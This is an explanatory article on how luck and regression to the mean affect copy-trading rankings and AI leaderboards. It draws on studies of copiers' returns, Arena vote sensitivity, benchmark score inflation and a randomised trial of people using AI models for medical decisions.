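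Liu and Tsay (2023), in *A normative theory of luck*, trace this idea to a 1991 model by the organisation theorist James March. In that model, as the number of competitors grows, the winner is increasingly likely to be the competitor with the most variable results, whatever its average.

In 2012, Denrell and Liu extended this argument with a model in which the very top performers can have less merit, on average, than those just below them. Success in the model depends on merit and on how strongly early success leads to more success, as when a hit song gets more airplay because it is already a hit. If the strength of this reinforcement varies more than merit does, an extreme result mostly indicates strong reinforcement.

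Liu and Tsay illustrate the model with 8,297 musical acts on the US Billboard 100 between 1980 and 2008. Acts that reached the top 20 could expect their next single to peak between 40th and 45th on average. The acts with the best predicted next position had peaked between 22nd and 30th. Bybit's leaderboard had similar reinforcement, because copiers pushed their leader up the ranking.

The distribution of luck also matters. Denrell, Liu and Le Mens (2017), in *When More Selection is Worse*, simulated 50 firms whose skill was either 1 or 0, with equal probability. Each firm's performance was its skill plus a random amount of luck that stayed fixed for the firm's life. In every period, new firms replaced the worst-performing 10%. The share of skilled firms kept rising when luck was normally distributed, but when luck had a long-tailed distribution, in which very large values occasionally occur,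 the share rose at first and then fell back towards one half.

When luck is long-tailed, a skill advantage of one point makes little difference to the chance of an enormous result, so an extreme performance can be weaker evidence of skill than a moderately good one. A firm whose performance is 1.6 has a 72% chance of being skilled, but one whose performance is 10 has only a 55% chance. If luck is normally distributed instead, the chances are 75% and almost 100%.

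The long-tailed distribution did not cause this problem when firms drew new luck in every period, because they then had to pass many separate tests to survive. Several good months are therefore better evidence of skill than one spectacular month. Checking a 30-day return every day does not provide thirty separate tests, because one lucky trade stays in the figure for a month.

This does not make second place a better choice in general. The music charts have unusually strong word of mouth, and in Liu and Tsay's own model of academic citations, the weakest performers relative to their success are in the middle of the range, not at the top. The practical warning for copiers is that an extraordinary return may reflect the risks a trader took more than the trader's skill.

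### Arena's top ten

On Arena, luck comes mainly from which voters and requests a model gets. In the week to 6 September 2026, Claude Fable 5 was first with 1,507 ± 5 points and Claude Opus 4.6 (High) was second with 1,505 ± 4, according to *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly summary of scores and margins of error from the Chinese technology site IT之家. All of the top ten had at least 1,492.

Luck explains very little of the difference in scores across the whole table. In November, Arena listed 427 models. The top model scored 1,527 points, and well over a hundred scored below 1,305. A margin of ±5 points means that luck has a standard deviation of about 2.5 points. Even if skill had a standard deviation of only 50 points, which is probably too low, luck would account for about 0.25% of the variance. An Arena score is therefore very reliable for telling a leading model from a weak one, though this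 doesn't establish how well it measures the usefulness of a model's advice.

Luck matters much more among the top ten because their scores are so close. The variance of their September scores was about 30, and their margins of error imply an average luck variance of about 11, so luck accounts for over a third of the variance and r is about 0.6. This calculation is rough because these ten models are the top of a much longer list, but it shows that scores can be less reliable for comparing the top ten than for comparing models across the whole list.

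Applying the shrinkage formula to each model's own margin lowers the top score from 1,507 to about 1,505. Claude Fable 5.1 (Max), a new entry in third place with 1,504 ± 11, drops to about 1,501, just behind the model in fourth. Its score falls more because it had only 2,906 votes.

These corrections make little difference to a user. With a 15-point gap, the first-place model would win about 52% of votes against the tenth, and removing two points changes that by about 0.3 percentage points. The formula may slightly understate differences between closely related models, and seven of the ten were Claude models. In *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.8 million Arena votes and found that votes between versions of one model were 1.37 times as decisive as the scores implied. Adjusting for this would raise the 52% to only 53%.

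The scores also held up over the next eleven weeks. This table compares the eight September models that were also in the top 15 in November.

| Model | Score, 6 September | Votes, 6 September | Score, 22 November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 (listed as High in November) | 1,507 ± 5 | 27,189 | 1,504 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (High) | 1,505 ± 4 | 72,099 | 1,503 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (Max) | 1,504 ± 11 | 2,906 | 1,502 |
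| Claude Opus 4.7 (High) | 1,502 ± 4 | 60,103 | 1,501 |
| Muse Spark 1.2 (xHigh) | 1,499 ± 10 | 3,240 | 1,493 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1,498 ± 3 | 76,015 | 1,496 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 1,494 ± 4 | 61,238 | 1,494 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (High) | 1,494 ± 9 | 5,125 | 1,498 |

The first four stayed in the same order and lost one to three points each. The two models that moved most, Muse Spark 1.2 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, had wide margins in September. Some of the movement may also come from new models joining the table, because Arena fits all the scores together.

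Top AI models usually lose their rank to better new models, whereas top traders usually fall because their good results stop. By November, new competitors had displaced all the September leaders from first place. *Gemini 4 系列包揽 Arena 文本榜前三* (杨, 2026), an article on the Chinese news site DoNews, reports that Claude Opus 5.5 took the lead in late September with 1,509 points and that Gemini 4 Argon overtook it four days later with 1,525. Argon's score had slipped to 1,520 by 22 November, as regression to the mean would predict, but it was still well above Opus 5.5.

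First place is a less reliable sign of skill when a table has few votes. On Arena's French-language table in December 2025, the top model scored 1,503 ± 47 points from 179 votes, and Arena gave its possible rank as anywhere from 1st to 38th. A user who chose it for being first would have been relying heavily on luck.

### How few votes can change first place

In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences*, Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) tested how much a ranking depends on individual votes. They estimated each vote's influence on the gap between two models, removed the most influential votes and recalculated the scores. In a set of 57,477 votes from Chatbot Arena, removing two was enough to change the top model from one version of GPT-4 to another. Removing three changed which model was fifth.

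Both decisive votes were upsets. The second-placed GPT-4 had lost to Vicuna-13B, ranked 43rd, and to a model ranked 45th. In the Bradley–Terry model, less likely results affect the scores more. If a model has a 95% chance of winning a vote, a loss pulls its score down almost twice as hard as a loss in an even match.

Other rankings were harder to change, though several still depended on few votes. Removing 18 of 10,501 votes changed first place on Arena's web development table, and removing 61 of 24,469 changed it on the search table. On MT-bench, which has expert judges and 80 carefully designed questions, it took removing 92 of 3,355 votes, or 2.7%. Huang and colleagues attribute the difference to the experts and the questions, but MT-bench also had only six models, which may have left wider gaps between them. The problem also occurs outside AI. In a dataset of 109,892 professional basketball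 games, removing 17 changed the top team.

The test looks for the votes whose removal would most affect the ranking, but losing two votes at random would almost never change the leader. Careless voting is a more realistic worry. Huang and colleagues cite a study in which replacing 10% of votes with random ones could move two models by up to five places. If two votes decide which of two models ranks higher, voters like them almost equally, and a user loses very little by picking the wrong one.

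### Benchmarks with few tasks

Luck often affects benchmark scores more than Arena scores, because many benchmarks contain only a few dozen or a few hundred tasks. *SOTA or Luck?* estimated how much luck inflates the top score on 14 benchmarks. For SWE-bench Verified, which has 500 software engineering tasks, the researchers drew 268 tasks at random, allowing repeats, and ranked the models again. They measured how much higher the winner scored on that draw than on all 500 tasks, averaged the difference over 5,000 draws, and scaled the average to the full benchmark.

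| Benchmark | Tasks | Top score | Adjusted top score | Models in the leading group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveBench instruction following | 50 | 86.8% | 82.9% | 19 of 81 |
| Tau2 Airline | 50 | 69.0% | 65.9% | 5 of 7 |
| Tau2 Telecom | 114 | 98.3% | 98.1% | 1 of 7 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 | 79.2% | 78.3% | 13 of 173 |
| WildBench v2 | 988 | 79.8% | 79.7% | 2 of 63 |

The leading group contains the models whose plausible ranks overlap, so the benchmark cannot reliably rank them. On SWE-bench Verified, two entries tied for first, but each came first in only about 30% of the draws, and the third-placed entry came first in 26%.

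The inflation there is 0.9 points. If 173 equally good models had independent luck on 500 tasks, the top scorer would beat its true score by about 5 points. The actual inflation is smaller because every model faces the same tasks, so an easy set raises all the scores together, and because most entries are too weak to win by luck. Still, 0.9 points matters for claims of progress, since seven of the 13 increases in the top score during 2025 were smaller than that.

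The researchers checked their method by choosing the winner on half of a benchmark's tasks and scoring it on the other half. Across the 14 benchmarks, the winner's score was too high by an average of 2.4 points, and the adjustment reduced the error to 0.7 points. The adjustment corrects only for luck in the choice of tasks, not for models that saw the questions in training or developers who test several private variants and publish the best.

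The role of luck in a benchmark ranking also depends on what the user wants to know. In *Quantifying Ranking Uncertainty in LLM Benchmarks*, Neuhof and Benjamini (2026) compared 15 models on the 57 subjects of the exam benchmark MMLU. The models were clearly distinguishable on those questions. But when the researchers treated the subjects as a sample of those the exam could have covered, the uncertainty intervals widened and overlapped, and any of three models could have ranked fourth. The wider intervals are the relevant ones for someone with a question about a subject outside the test.

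Models ranked next to each other often can't be reliably told apart. In *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, the gap between neighbours exceeded noise in only 18% of pairs for summarisation and 5% for question answering. Some of its datasets had as few as 40 examples.

Checking a leaderboard repeatedly adds another source of error, because each check is another chance to find a false difference. In *Rank Confidence Sequences*, Khosravi and Huo (2026) simulated six equally accurate models and examined the results 200 times as they came in. Methods with a nominal error rate of 5% produced at least one false difference in 30% to 51% of runs. Khosravi and Huo propose intervals that stay valid however often people check, which would suit a public leaderboard better than intervals meant for a single reading.

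More testing reduces all of this luck, but slowly. Halving the inflation of the top score takes about four times as many tasks, just as halving the width of Arena's intervals takes about four times as many votes. A benchmark's publisher can write more tasks, and Arena can collect thousands of votes in a few weeks. But a trader adds only one month of results per month, and by the time the record is long enough to judge skill by, the market or the trader's methods may have changed.

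## What copiers of top-ranked traders earned

In the most direct test, copying the traders with the highest past returns led to heavy losses. Another study found that copiers' trades tended to do worse than the market. Choosing traders by risk as well as return gave better results, and spreading money across several traders helped copiers avoid large losses. Experiments suggest that people take more risk after seeing a list of winners.

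### Choosing leaders by past return

Dorfleitner, Fischer and colleagues (2018), in *To follow or not to follow*, compared several rules that a copier could use to pick leaders. The simplest rule, investing in the traders with the highest accumulated returns, led to high losses. Luck alone would not explain those losses, because copiers of ordinary traders who had been lucky should have earned roughly an average return, minus costs.

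Risk and trading costs probably explain much of the rest. A portfolio that gains 50% and then loses 50% ends with 75% of its starting value, although its average return is zero. Risk-takers tend to top profit tables, and their copiers face the same swings. Dorfleitner and colleagues also found that very active traders earned lower returns, as one would expect if each trade costs money.

Choosing leaders by the Sharpe ratio improved the results. The ratio measures how much return a trader earned for the risk taken:

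Sharpe ratio = (average return − risk-free return) / standard deviation of returns

The risk-free return is what a very safe investment, such as a short-term government bond, would have paid. Suppose it is zero, and one trader averages 10% a month with a standard deviation of 40%, while another averages 3% with a standard deviation of 6%. The first trader ranks higher by profit, but the second ranks higher by Sharpe ratio, with 0.5 against 0.25.

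The Sharpe ratio can still miss serious risks. *A Primer on Social Trading Networks*, which analysed trades from the four major platforms in 2012, found that leaders' returns were not normally distributed, so the average and standard deviation describe them poorly. A trader who makes 1% in almost every month but occasionally loses half the account will have an excellent Sharpe ratio until the first big loss.

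In Dorfleitner and colleagues' comparison, only sophisticated rules that used information about the risk of leaders' portfolios made money. Even these did not beat the market after transaction costs. The researchers judged them with the Carhart four-factor model, which separates a return into several parts:

return − risk-free return = α + b × market + s × size + v × value + m × momentum + error

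"Market" is the return of the whole stock market above the risk-free return. The other three factors are the extra returns of small companies over large ones, of cheap shares over expensive ones, and of recent winners over recent losers (momentum). In this model, a leader's gain from buying last year's best shares counts as momentum, though it may look like skill. Alpha (α) is the return left after accounting for all four factors, and no rule produced a positive alpha after costs.

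Leaders with more copiers, or more money invested by copiers, did not tend to earn higher returns. This is evidence against rankings that reward popularity, such as Bybit's.

### What the average leader and the average copier earned

*Benefits from social trading?* (Oehler, Horn and Wendt, 2016) analysed 1,084 certificates, issued in 2012 and 2013, that let investors put money into the portfolios of traders on the platform wikifolio. On average, the certificates did not outperform the market either. Those with a geographical focus did better than those without, perhaps because their managers knew particular markets well. But a subgroup can also do well by luck, so the result would need to hold in later years before a copier could rely on it.

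The average leader's return can differ greatly from the average copier's, because most copiers follow a few leaders. *Copy Trading* (Apesteguia, Oechssler and Weidenholzer, 2018) reports data collected from four platforms in May 2018. The most-copied 5% of leaders accounted for 92.8% of all copying relationships on eToro and 61.1% on ZuluTrade. A study that gives every leader equal weight therefore mostly measures leaders whom hardly anyone copies.

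Records of copiers' own transactions avoid this problem. *Do Individual Investors Trade on Investment-related Internet Postings?* (Ammann and Schaub, 2020) uses such records from a leading European platform for 2013 and 2014. They cover 2,161 portfolios managed by 1,314 traders, and about €234 million moving in and out. Copiers' investments grew from €6.2 million to €52.9 million over the two years, but their trades tended to underperform common benchmarks.

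### Leaders who attract money by writing about their trades

Ammann and Schaub mainly studied whether leaders' comments influenced copiers. They analysed about 29,000 comments and compared each portfolio with itself on different days, which removes the effect of lasting differences between leaders, such as reputation. The day after a leader commented, net investment in the portfolio was about 6% higher than its daily average. New investment rose by more than 10%, but withdrawals rose too. The effect on net investment lasted about three weeks.

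Leaders might comment when something else is attracting copiers, such as a recent trade or news about a company in the portfolio. Ammann and Schaub removed comments that coincided with either, and the relationship between comments and copying remained. They also ran an experiment in which people chose between two portfolios from the platform. They randomly placed a positive comment on one portfolio's page and a negative comment on the other's. People were more likely to choose the portfolio with the positive comment, and those who knew less about finance reacted more strongly.

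Neither the presence of a comment nor its tone predicted a portfolio's later performance. Copiers moved money in response to comments, but the trades they made after comments performed about as well as their trades on other days. The response came from small investors, while large ones showed no reaction.

*Self-attribution bias and overconfidence among nonprofessional traders* (Czaja and Röder, 2020) found that leaders who credited themselves for their successes in their comments went on to underperform, yet their portfolios attracted more money.

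LeCompte, in *Social Trading Leader Overconfidence and Influence*, summarises the figures from an earlier version of the study, which covered 3,519 portfolios on a large European platform between June 2012 and November 2016. The researchers compared how often leaders used first-person and third-person pronouns in their comments to measure whether they credited themselves. Over the next 360 days, the self-crediting leaders lost an average of 1.14%, while the others gained 0.7%. In the first 90 days, the money in the self-crediting leaders' portfolios grew by 23% more than the money in other leaders' portfolios. On average, their copiers did worse than the copiers of other leaders.

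The gap of 1.84 percentage points is modest, about $18 on a $1,000 investment, and far less than a copier can lose in a day with a highly leveraged cryptocurrency trader. Counting pronouns is also a crude measure of overconfidence, because a leader who carefully explains each decision may write "I" often. But the finding is relevant to rankings that adjust for risk. The self-crediting leaders traded more and diversified less, yet their returns were no more volatile than other leaders', so a volatility measure would not have singled them out in advance.

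### Seeing winners makes people take more risk

Records from a platform cannot easily show whether copying makes people take risks or attracts people who already like risk. Apesteguia and colleagues tested this in a laboratory experiment with 176 people at the University of Heidelberg in 2017. Participants first chose among lotteries, which showed how much risk they were willing to take. Then, in each of two rounds, they invested in one of four assets and decided when to sell.

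Every asset started at a price of 100 and lasted up to 40 periods. Asset A's price never changed. The others rose or fell at random, and two of them could crash to 50 and stay there. In each period, the riskiest asset, D, had a 4% chance of crashing and otherwise rose by 10% or fell by 3% with equal probability. Over 40 periods, it had about an 80% chance of crashing. Its average final price would be about 118, lower than the 122 for asset B, which couldn't crash. The participants knew all of this and could simulate the assets' prices as often as they liked before investing.

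Before the second round, the researchers showed a baseline group of 80 participants nothing new. They showed a second group of 48 the baseline group's first-round choices and profits, ranked from highest to lowest profit. A third group of 48 saw the same list with a copy button beside each person. Anyone who pressed it received whatever that person earned in the second round, without knowing which asset the person would choose.

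| Group | People | Share choosing the riskiest asset in round two |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 80 | 32.5% |
| Saw others' results | 48 | 47.9% |
| Saw results and could copy | 48 | 65% |
| Members of the copy group who did not copy | 31 | 51.6% |

The 65% includes people who copied someone who had picked D in the first round. In the baseline group, the share picking D rose from 15% in the first round to 32.5% in the second, so experience alone led people to take more risk. Seeing others' results raised the share by about another 15 percentage points, and adding the copy button raised it by 17 more.

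The evidence that seeing others' results had an effect is stronger than the evidence that the button added to it. The difference between the baseline group and the group that saw results was statistically significant. The two groups of 48 are too small to measure the button's added effect precisely. If the button had no effect, a gap at least as large as the one between 23 and 31 people would still occur about one time in ten.

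Copiers relied heavily on rank. Of the 17 copiers, 15 chose someone from the top five, and 12 chose the person in first place. Participants saw five people at a time and had to click for more. In the copy group, 29% never looked past the first screen, compared with 4% of those who could not copy. Those who stopped there never saw how badly the riskiest asset could turn out. People who made more cautious lottery choices were more likely to copy. They may have hoped that copying a successful person would be safe, but almost all the copiers chose someone who had taken the largest risk.

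Yet the copy group earned the highest average payoff. The top-ranked person, whom 12 people had copied, unexpectedly switched to the low-risk asset B in the second round and did well. Apesteguia and colleagues say this shows why one lucky result cannot justify a decision. The copiers also faced a basic difficulty with delegation, since they could not see what the person they had chosen would do next.

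Apesteguia and colleagues conclude that copy trading leads to excessive risk. How much risk is excessive depends on people's preferences, which the experiment measured imperfectly. Even in the first round, 41% of participants chose an asset riskier than their lottery choice had implied. But whether the standard is the lottery choice or the first-round choice, people who saw others' results moved further from it. The researchers expect a stronger effect on real platforms, where people may credit top traders with skill and cannot easily see how much risk those traders took.

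An online experiment with 807 experienced retail investors found a smaller effect. Participants traded one stock in each of two rounds, at historical prices that changed every 0.8 seconds. After the first round, everyone saw their own result, and a randomly chosen group also saw the results of three people who had earned a great deal. In the second round, that group held riskier portfolios, by about 0.2 standard deviations, and traded a larger total volume, by about 0.13 standard deviations. Researchers usually consider differences of this size small.

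Seeing the top earners did not change how much people earned. With no trading fees and no way to predict prices, extra trading and risk should make little difference to average profits. However, those who saw the top earners were less satisfied with their own performance and believed that the average participant had earned more. Leaderboards may have the same effect on copiers, since they show the best results most prominently and can make ordinary results look like failure.

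### Where copying helped

Research on eToro gives a more favourable picture, though not of copying the top-ranked trader. A 2012 study by Pan, Altshuler and Pentland, cited by Apesteguia and colleagues, found that the traders people followed were often, but not always, the most successful. It also found that eToro users tended to make their trading more volatile and to overreact to the market.

Apesteguia and colleagues also cite Liu and colleagues, who found in 2014 that copied trades were more likely than ordinary trades to make a profit. But the profitable copied trades had smaller returns, and the unprofitable ones usually had larger losses.

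Copiers can earn a poor overall return even when most of their trades are profitable. Suppose 80 of 100 copied trades make $5 each and the other 20 lose $25 each. The copier loses $100 overall. Someone who makes $10 on each of 50 trades and loses $10 on each of another 50 breaks even. Some platforms let customers rank traders by their percentage of profitable trades, which would put the losing strategy first. Traders can raise that percentage by selling winners quickly and holding losers in the hope of a recovery.

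Copying several leaders seems to help people avoid the worst results. *To Mirror or Not to Mirror* (Lu, 2017), an MIT master's thesis supervised by Pentland, examined how eToro users choose and drop leaders. Users who spread their money over a changing group of leaders, which Lu calls foraging, avoided significant losses but made no outstanding gains. Lu compares them to index fund investors.

Copying several leaders instead of one helps mainly by lowering risk. If each leader's monthly return has a standard deviation of 20% and their returns are independent, splitting money equally among four of them reduces the standard deviation to 10%. If their returns have a correlation of 0.5, perhaps because they trade similar assets, the standard deviation falls only to about 16%. The expected return is still the average of the four leaders' expected returns, so diversification doesn't make up for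 a lack of skill.

Commissions can also reduce this benefit. With TraderWagon's 10% commission on profits, a copier who made $100 with one leader and lost $100 with another would pay $10 despite making nothing overall.

Whether copying helps also depends on what the copier would otherwise do. Ammann and Schaub cite research showing that individual investors tend to earn negative returns after accounting for risk, partly because overconfidence makes them trade too much. Someone who would otherwise bet often on currencies may lose less by copying a cautious leader, while someone who would otherwise hold an index fund will probably do worse. Most of the results above compare copying with the market, so they are more useful to the index fund investor. To find out whether copying helps the currency trader, a platform would need to randomly assign willing customers to copy leaders or trade for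 themselves.

### How a fund can gain while its investors lose

Mutual fund investors chased past performance long before copy trading existed, and much of their money arrived after the good results. Apesteguia and colleagues cite a 1998 study by Sirri and Tufano, which found that only the very best-performing funds attracted new money. Röder and Walter describe a broader pattern for mutual funds.

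Apesteguia and colleagues point out that chasing performance need not hurt fund investors, except through high fees. If past returns don't predict future ones, switching funds doesn't change investors' expected return before costs. But switching makes a fund's published record a poor guide to what its investors earned.

A fund's published return shows how much a dollar invested at the start would have grown. Investors' combined result also depends on how much money was in the fund at each point. Suppose a fund starts with $1 million and gains 50% in its first year. That gain attracts another $9 million, and the fund then loses 20% in its second year. Its two-year return is +20%, because 1.5 × 0.8 = 1.2. But its investors have put in $10 million and have $8.4 million left, a combined loss of $1.6 million.

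To compare the two results as annual rates, the investors' return is the rate r at which their deposits would have grown to the final amount:

1 × (1 + r)² + 9 × (1 + r) = 8.4

The investors' money-weighted return is about −14.7% a year, while the fund reports a gain of about 9.5% a year. Even if the fund had returned nothing in the second year, it would report a two-year gain of 50%, while its investors would have made only 5% on the money they put in.

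The gap could be wider in copy trading, because leaders can take more risk than most mutual funds and customers often choose them on a month's results or less. Röder and Walter also found that flows into and out of copied portfolios were highly persistent, so portfolios that were attracting money tended to keep attracting it. A platform could show customers the gap by publishing each leader's return beside what that leader's copiers earned as a percentage of the money they had committed.

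### An illustrative breakdown of a copier's shortfall

A copier's return can fall short of the leader's displayed return for several reasons. The following calculation uses invented figures to separate them.

A leader tops a table with a 30-day return of 30%. A customer commits $1,000, hoping it will grow to $1,300. Over the next 30 days, the leader gains 4% in the first five days and then loses 2%, for a total gain of 1.9%. The customer starts copying on the fifth day. The copied orders go through slightly after the leader's, at worse prices that cost the customer 2% over the period, and trading fees cost another 1.5%. The customer had planned to stop after 30 days but, hoping to recover, stays for ten more, during which the leader loses another 5%.

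| Step | Value of $1,000 | Shortfall added |
|---|---|---|
| The displayed return repeats | $1,300 | – |
| Regression to the mean: the leader gains only 1.9% | $1,019 | $281 |
| Late entry: the copier misses the first five days | $980 | $39 |
| Execution delay: the copier gets worse prices | $960 | $20 |
| Fees | $946 | $14 |
| Late exit: the copier stays ten days too long | $899 | $47 |

The copier hopes to end with $1,300 but ends with $899, and regression to the mean accounts for 70% of the $401 shortfall. That part mostly reflects a false expectation, because nobody could have counted on another 30% gain. The copier actually loses $101 of the original $1,000. An investor who joined on the first day, stayed for the same 40 days and paid no extra costs would have had $968, so late entry, worse prices and fees account for about $70 of the copier's loss.

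Delays and fees cost copiers money more predictably than bad timing does. If a leader's results are pure luck, the days a copier misses are as likely to be bad as good, and copying for longer has no expected cost before fees. Timing matters more when results follow a pattern, as they did for copiers of Bybit's Gold portfolios, who typically made money for about a week and then lost it.

The delay cost also depends on how often the leader trades. If each order costs the copier 0.1% of the account, twenty orders cost about 2%, while copying a leader who makes two trades a year costs very little. A strategy that makes many small gains can therefore be profitable for the leader even if every copier loses money.

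### The copiers who stayed with Aschenbrenner

A case from 2026 shows how far a copier's result can differ from the leader's. Leopold Aschenbrenner's hedge fund, Situational Awareness, bet heavily on companies supplying AI infrastructure. In March, Autopilot, an app that builds portfolios from the public disclosures of well-known investors and politicians, launched a copy of the fund's holdings. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *5,000 investors still copy the AI trader who blew up* that about $32 million had flowed into the copy by late July.

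The fund lost 67% in July. Its lenders demanded more collateral, and it had to sell most of its public holdings to the investment firm Citadel at a 10% discount. Autopilot let customers who were copying the fund leave or stay. They withdrew $3 million to $5 million, and more than 5,000 people kept about $28 million invested.

The copy lost about 30% in July, less than half as much as the fund. Stanciuc attributes the difference to leverage. Fortune (2026), citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that the fund borrowed $3 to $4 for every dollar of its own capital. A fund that borrows $3 for each $1 of capital owns $4 of shares, so a 25% fall in their price wipes out its capital. Autopilot's customers did not borrow, so nobody could force them to sell when prices were low.

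Leverage probably does not explain the whole difference. With that much borrowing, a 30% fall across its holdings would have cost the fund more than all of its capital, yet the fund kept a third of its value. It must have held a different mix of investments from the copy or reduced its bets during the month. The copy couldn't reproduce everything the fund did because it relied on 13F filings, the quarterly reports in which large US investment managers list their holdings. These filings leave out cash, private investments and short positions, which gain when prices fall.

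By 6 August, the copy had risen 35% from its low and was up 53.4% since its launch in March, but someone who joined shortly before the July crash could still have been losing money. The customers who stayed may have been patient, unwilling to accept a loss, or not paying attention. The amount of money that remained does not show which, and one case cannot show how copiers usually react to a crash.

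The copiers who stayed then faced a long disclosure delay. Beren (2026) reports in *Leopold Aschenbrenner's AI Fund Cut Its Reported Holdings 92% in One Quarter* that the fund's listed holdings fell from $20.24 billion on 30 June to $1.58 billion on 30 September. The filing that showed this was dated 16 November, 47 days after the quarter ended. If the fund sold a share on 1 July, a copier who relied only on the filings could have kept it for another four and a half months.

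Such a delay can be expensive. In August, the Autopilot copy had about 30% of its money in the cloud computing company Nebius and 12% in CoreWeave, a competitor. The fund sold its shares in both during the third quarter, and over the month before Beren's article of 18 November, Nebius fell by 34% and CoreWeave by 19%. A portfolio that still held the August proportions when that month began would have lost about 12% of its value on those two stocks. News reports had already covered the fund's large sale to Citadel in August, so an attentive copier could have left without waiting for the filing.

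The fund's new portfolio is also harder to copy. About $1 billion of the $1.58 billion is in call options, which give the holder the right to buy shares at a fixed price. The filing lists the options at the value of the underlying shares and omits their fixed prices and expiry dates, so it doesn't show how much the fund stands to gain or lose. Autopilot's customers don't trade options. They could buy the underlying shares instead, but if the share price fell, they could lose much more than an option would have cost.

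## Whether a higher-ranked AI gives its user better advice

A model near the top of an AI leaderboard usually gives better answers than one far below it, and it will probably still do so next month. Copy traders can't expect the same of top-ranked traders. But a higher score is weaker evidence when choosing between two leading models, and even a much better model may not lead its user to a better decision. In one large medical trial, people who used AI models made no better decisions than people who didn't, although the models recognised most of the conditions when tested alone.

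### Why a high score usually carries over to new tasks

Models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others. *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) analysed Artificial Analysis' leaderboard from 6 July 2026. The main analysis used the 96 entries with scores on all twelve benchmarks, which ranged from graduate-level science questions to multi-step banking tasks. Every pair of benchmarks was positively correlated, and the average correlation was 0.79. At that average, if scores follow a normal distribution, a model that beats another on one benchmark has about an 80% chance of beating it on a second. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2026) reports that earlier studies of other models and tests found average correlations of 0.56 and 0.73.

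A harder test is to predict scores on a benchmark that the ranking left out. Zhu did this for four benchmarks that imitate paid or multi-step work. He predicted each model's score from its average on the other eleven, and the predictions accounted for 77% of the differences between models' scores.

Some scores predict a model's performance on a different task better than others. *SimBench* (2025) measured how well models can simulate human behaviour, which is far from what most benchmarks test. The results correlated at 0.94 with scores on the knowledge exam MMLU-Pro and 0.71 with Chatbot Arena scores, but only 0.48 with scores on a mathematics competition.

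An AI model also keeps its skill after losing first place. GPT-4 led Epoch AI's index of model capabilities for about a year after its release in March 2023, and the next-longest lead, by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months. Better models overtook both, so someone who keeps using a former leader still gets the same quality of answers, as long as the company doesn't change the model.

### Why the leading models are harder to compare

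Much of the agreement between benchmarks comes from the gap between old models and new ones. Zhu found that a single factor, roughly a model's general ability, explained most of what the benchmarks had in common, and that release date accounted for about half of the variation in that factor. A leaderboard that covers models from many months is therefore partly a ranking by release date, which doesn't help someone choose between two models released in the same month.

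An invented example shows how large the effect could be. Suppose 79% of the variance in benchmark scores comes from general ability and 21% from skills that only one benchmark tests. Two such benchmarks have a correlation of 0.79. Among the leading models, general ability might vary only a tenth as much, while the specific skills vary as before:

correlation = 7.9 / (7.9 + 21) ≈ 0.27

The chance that the winner on one benchmark also wins on the other then falls from about 80% to 59%.

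When Zhu removed the effect of release date from the scores, the main factor's share of the common variance fell from 74.5% to 59.6%. The 95% interval for the change ran from a 5-point rise to a 33-point drop, so the data are consistent with anything from almost no effect to a very large one.

Some skills may be almost unrelated. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) found positive correlations between all six of its main benchmarks, but the correlation between HumanEval (a coding test) and MMLU-Pro was only 0.04. The study required only five models for a correlation, so that figure could be far off.

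AI models can also improve in general without improving at a particular task. *ChatGPT Is Still Not Good Enough at Giving Care-Seeking Advice* tested 16 ChatGPT models on 45 descriptions of patients, asking whether each patient needed emergency care, other medical care or only self-care. The best model, o1-mini, was right 78% of the time, and newer models were no better overall. All of these models are now old, but a user at the time who switched to the newest one for this advice could easily have gained nothing.

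### What happened when people used AI for medical decisions

A benchmark tests a model alone, but the usefulness of its advice also depends on what the user asks and what they do with the answer. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues tested the whole process in a randomised trial with 1,298 UK adults. They collected the data between August and October 2024 and published the results in *Nature Medicine* in 2026.

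Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, including one in which a student suddenly gets a severe headache at the cinema. They agreed on the right course of action for each, on a five-point scale from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that could explain the symptoms. The researchers randomly assigned participants to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+, or whatever they would normally use at home, which for most people was a web search or their own knowledge. Each group gave 600 responses.

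| Result | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone named a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model named one in conversation with a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Model alone chose the right action | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |

Participants who used the models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right action in fewer than 44.2%. The control group chose the right action about as often but had 1.76 times the odds of naming a relevant condition.

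Part of the loss came from what people told the models. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations closely, and in 16 of them the participant's first message left out important information. Further loss came after the models replied. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and 34.0% of these were correct, compared with 38.7% of the conditions in participants' final answers. People therefore picked out the right suggestions only slightly better than chance.

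These losses limit how much a higher-ranked model could help. On average, the share of cases in which a relevant condition appeared fell by about 26 percentage points from the model's answers alone to its conversations with users, and by at least another 34 from the conversations to the users' final answers. A model that scored 100% alone would have an advantage of only about five points over these three models before those losses.

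The models' order also changed. Command R+ was the worst of the three at naming conditions when working alone, but it named one most often in conversation. The margins of error were about six points, so this reversal could be due to chance. On courses of action, GPT-4o beat Llama 3 by 16 points when the models worked alone, yet neither model's users did significantly better than the control group.

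Bean and colleagues then checked whether ordinary tests would have predicted these results. They scored the models on 236 questions covering the same conditions from MedQA, a benchmark based on medical licensing exams. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on the questions while its users scored below 20%. They also replaced the participants with AI-simulated patients, who named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time. The simulated patients' results on this task were unrelated to how well real people did in the same scenarios.

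All three models are much less capable than those of late 2026. Bean and colleagues expect newer models to score higher on medical benchmarks but say it is unclear whether their users will do better. A newer model might ask for missing symptoms and give one clear recommendation, which would address both main failures. The participants were also imagining an illness, and someone with a real headache might describe it better or might panic.

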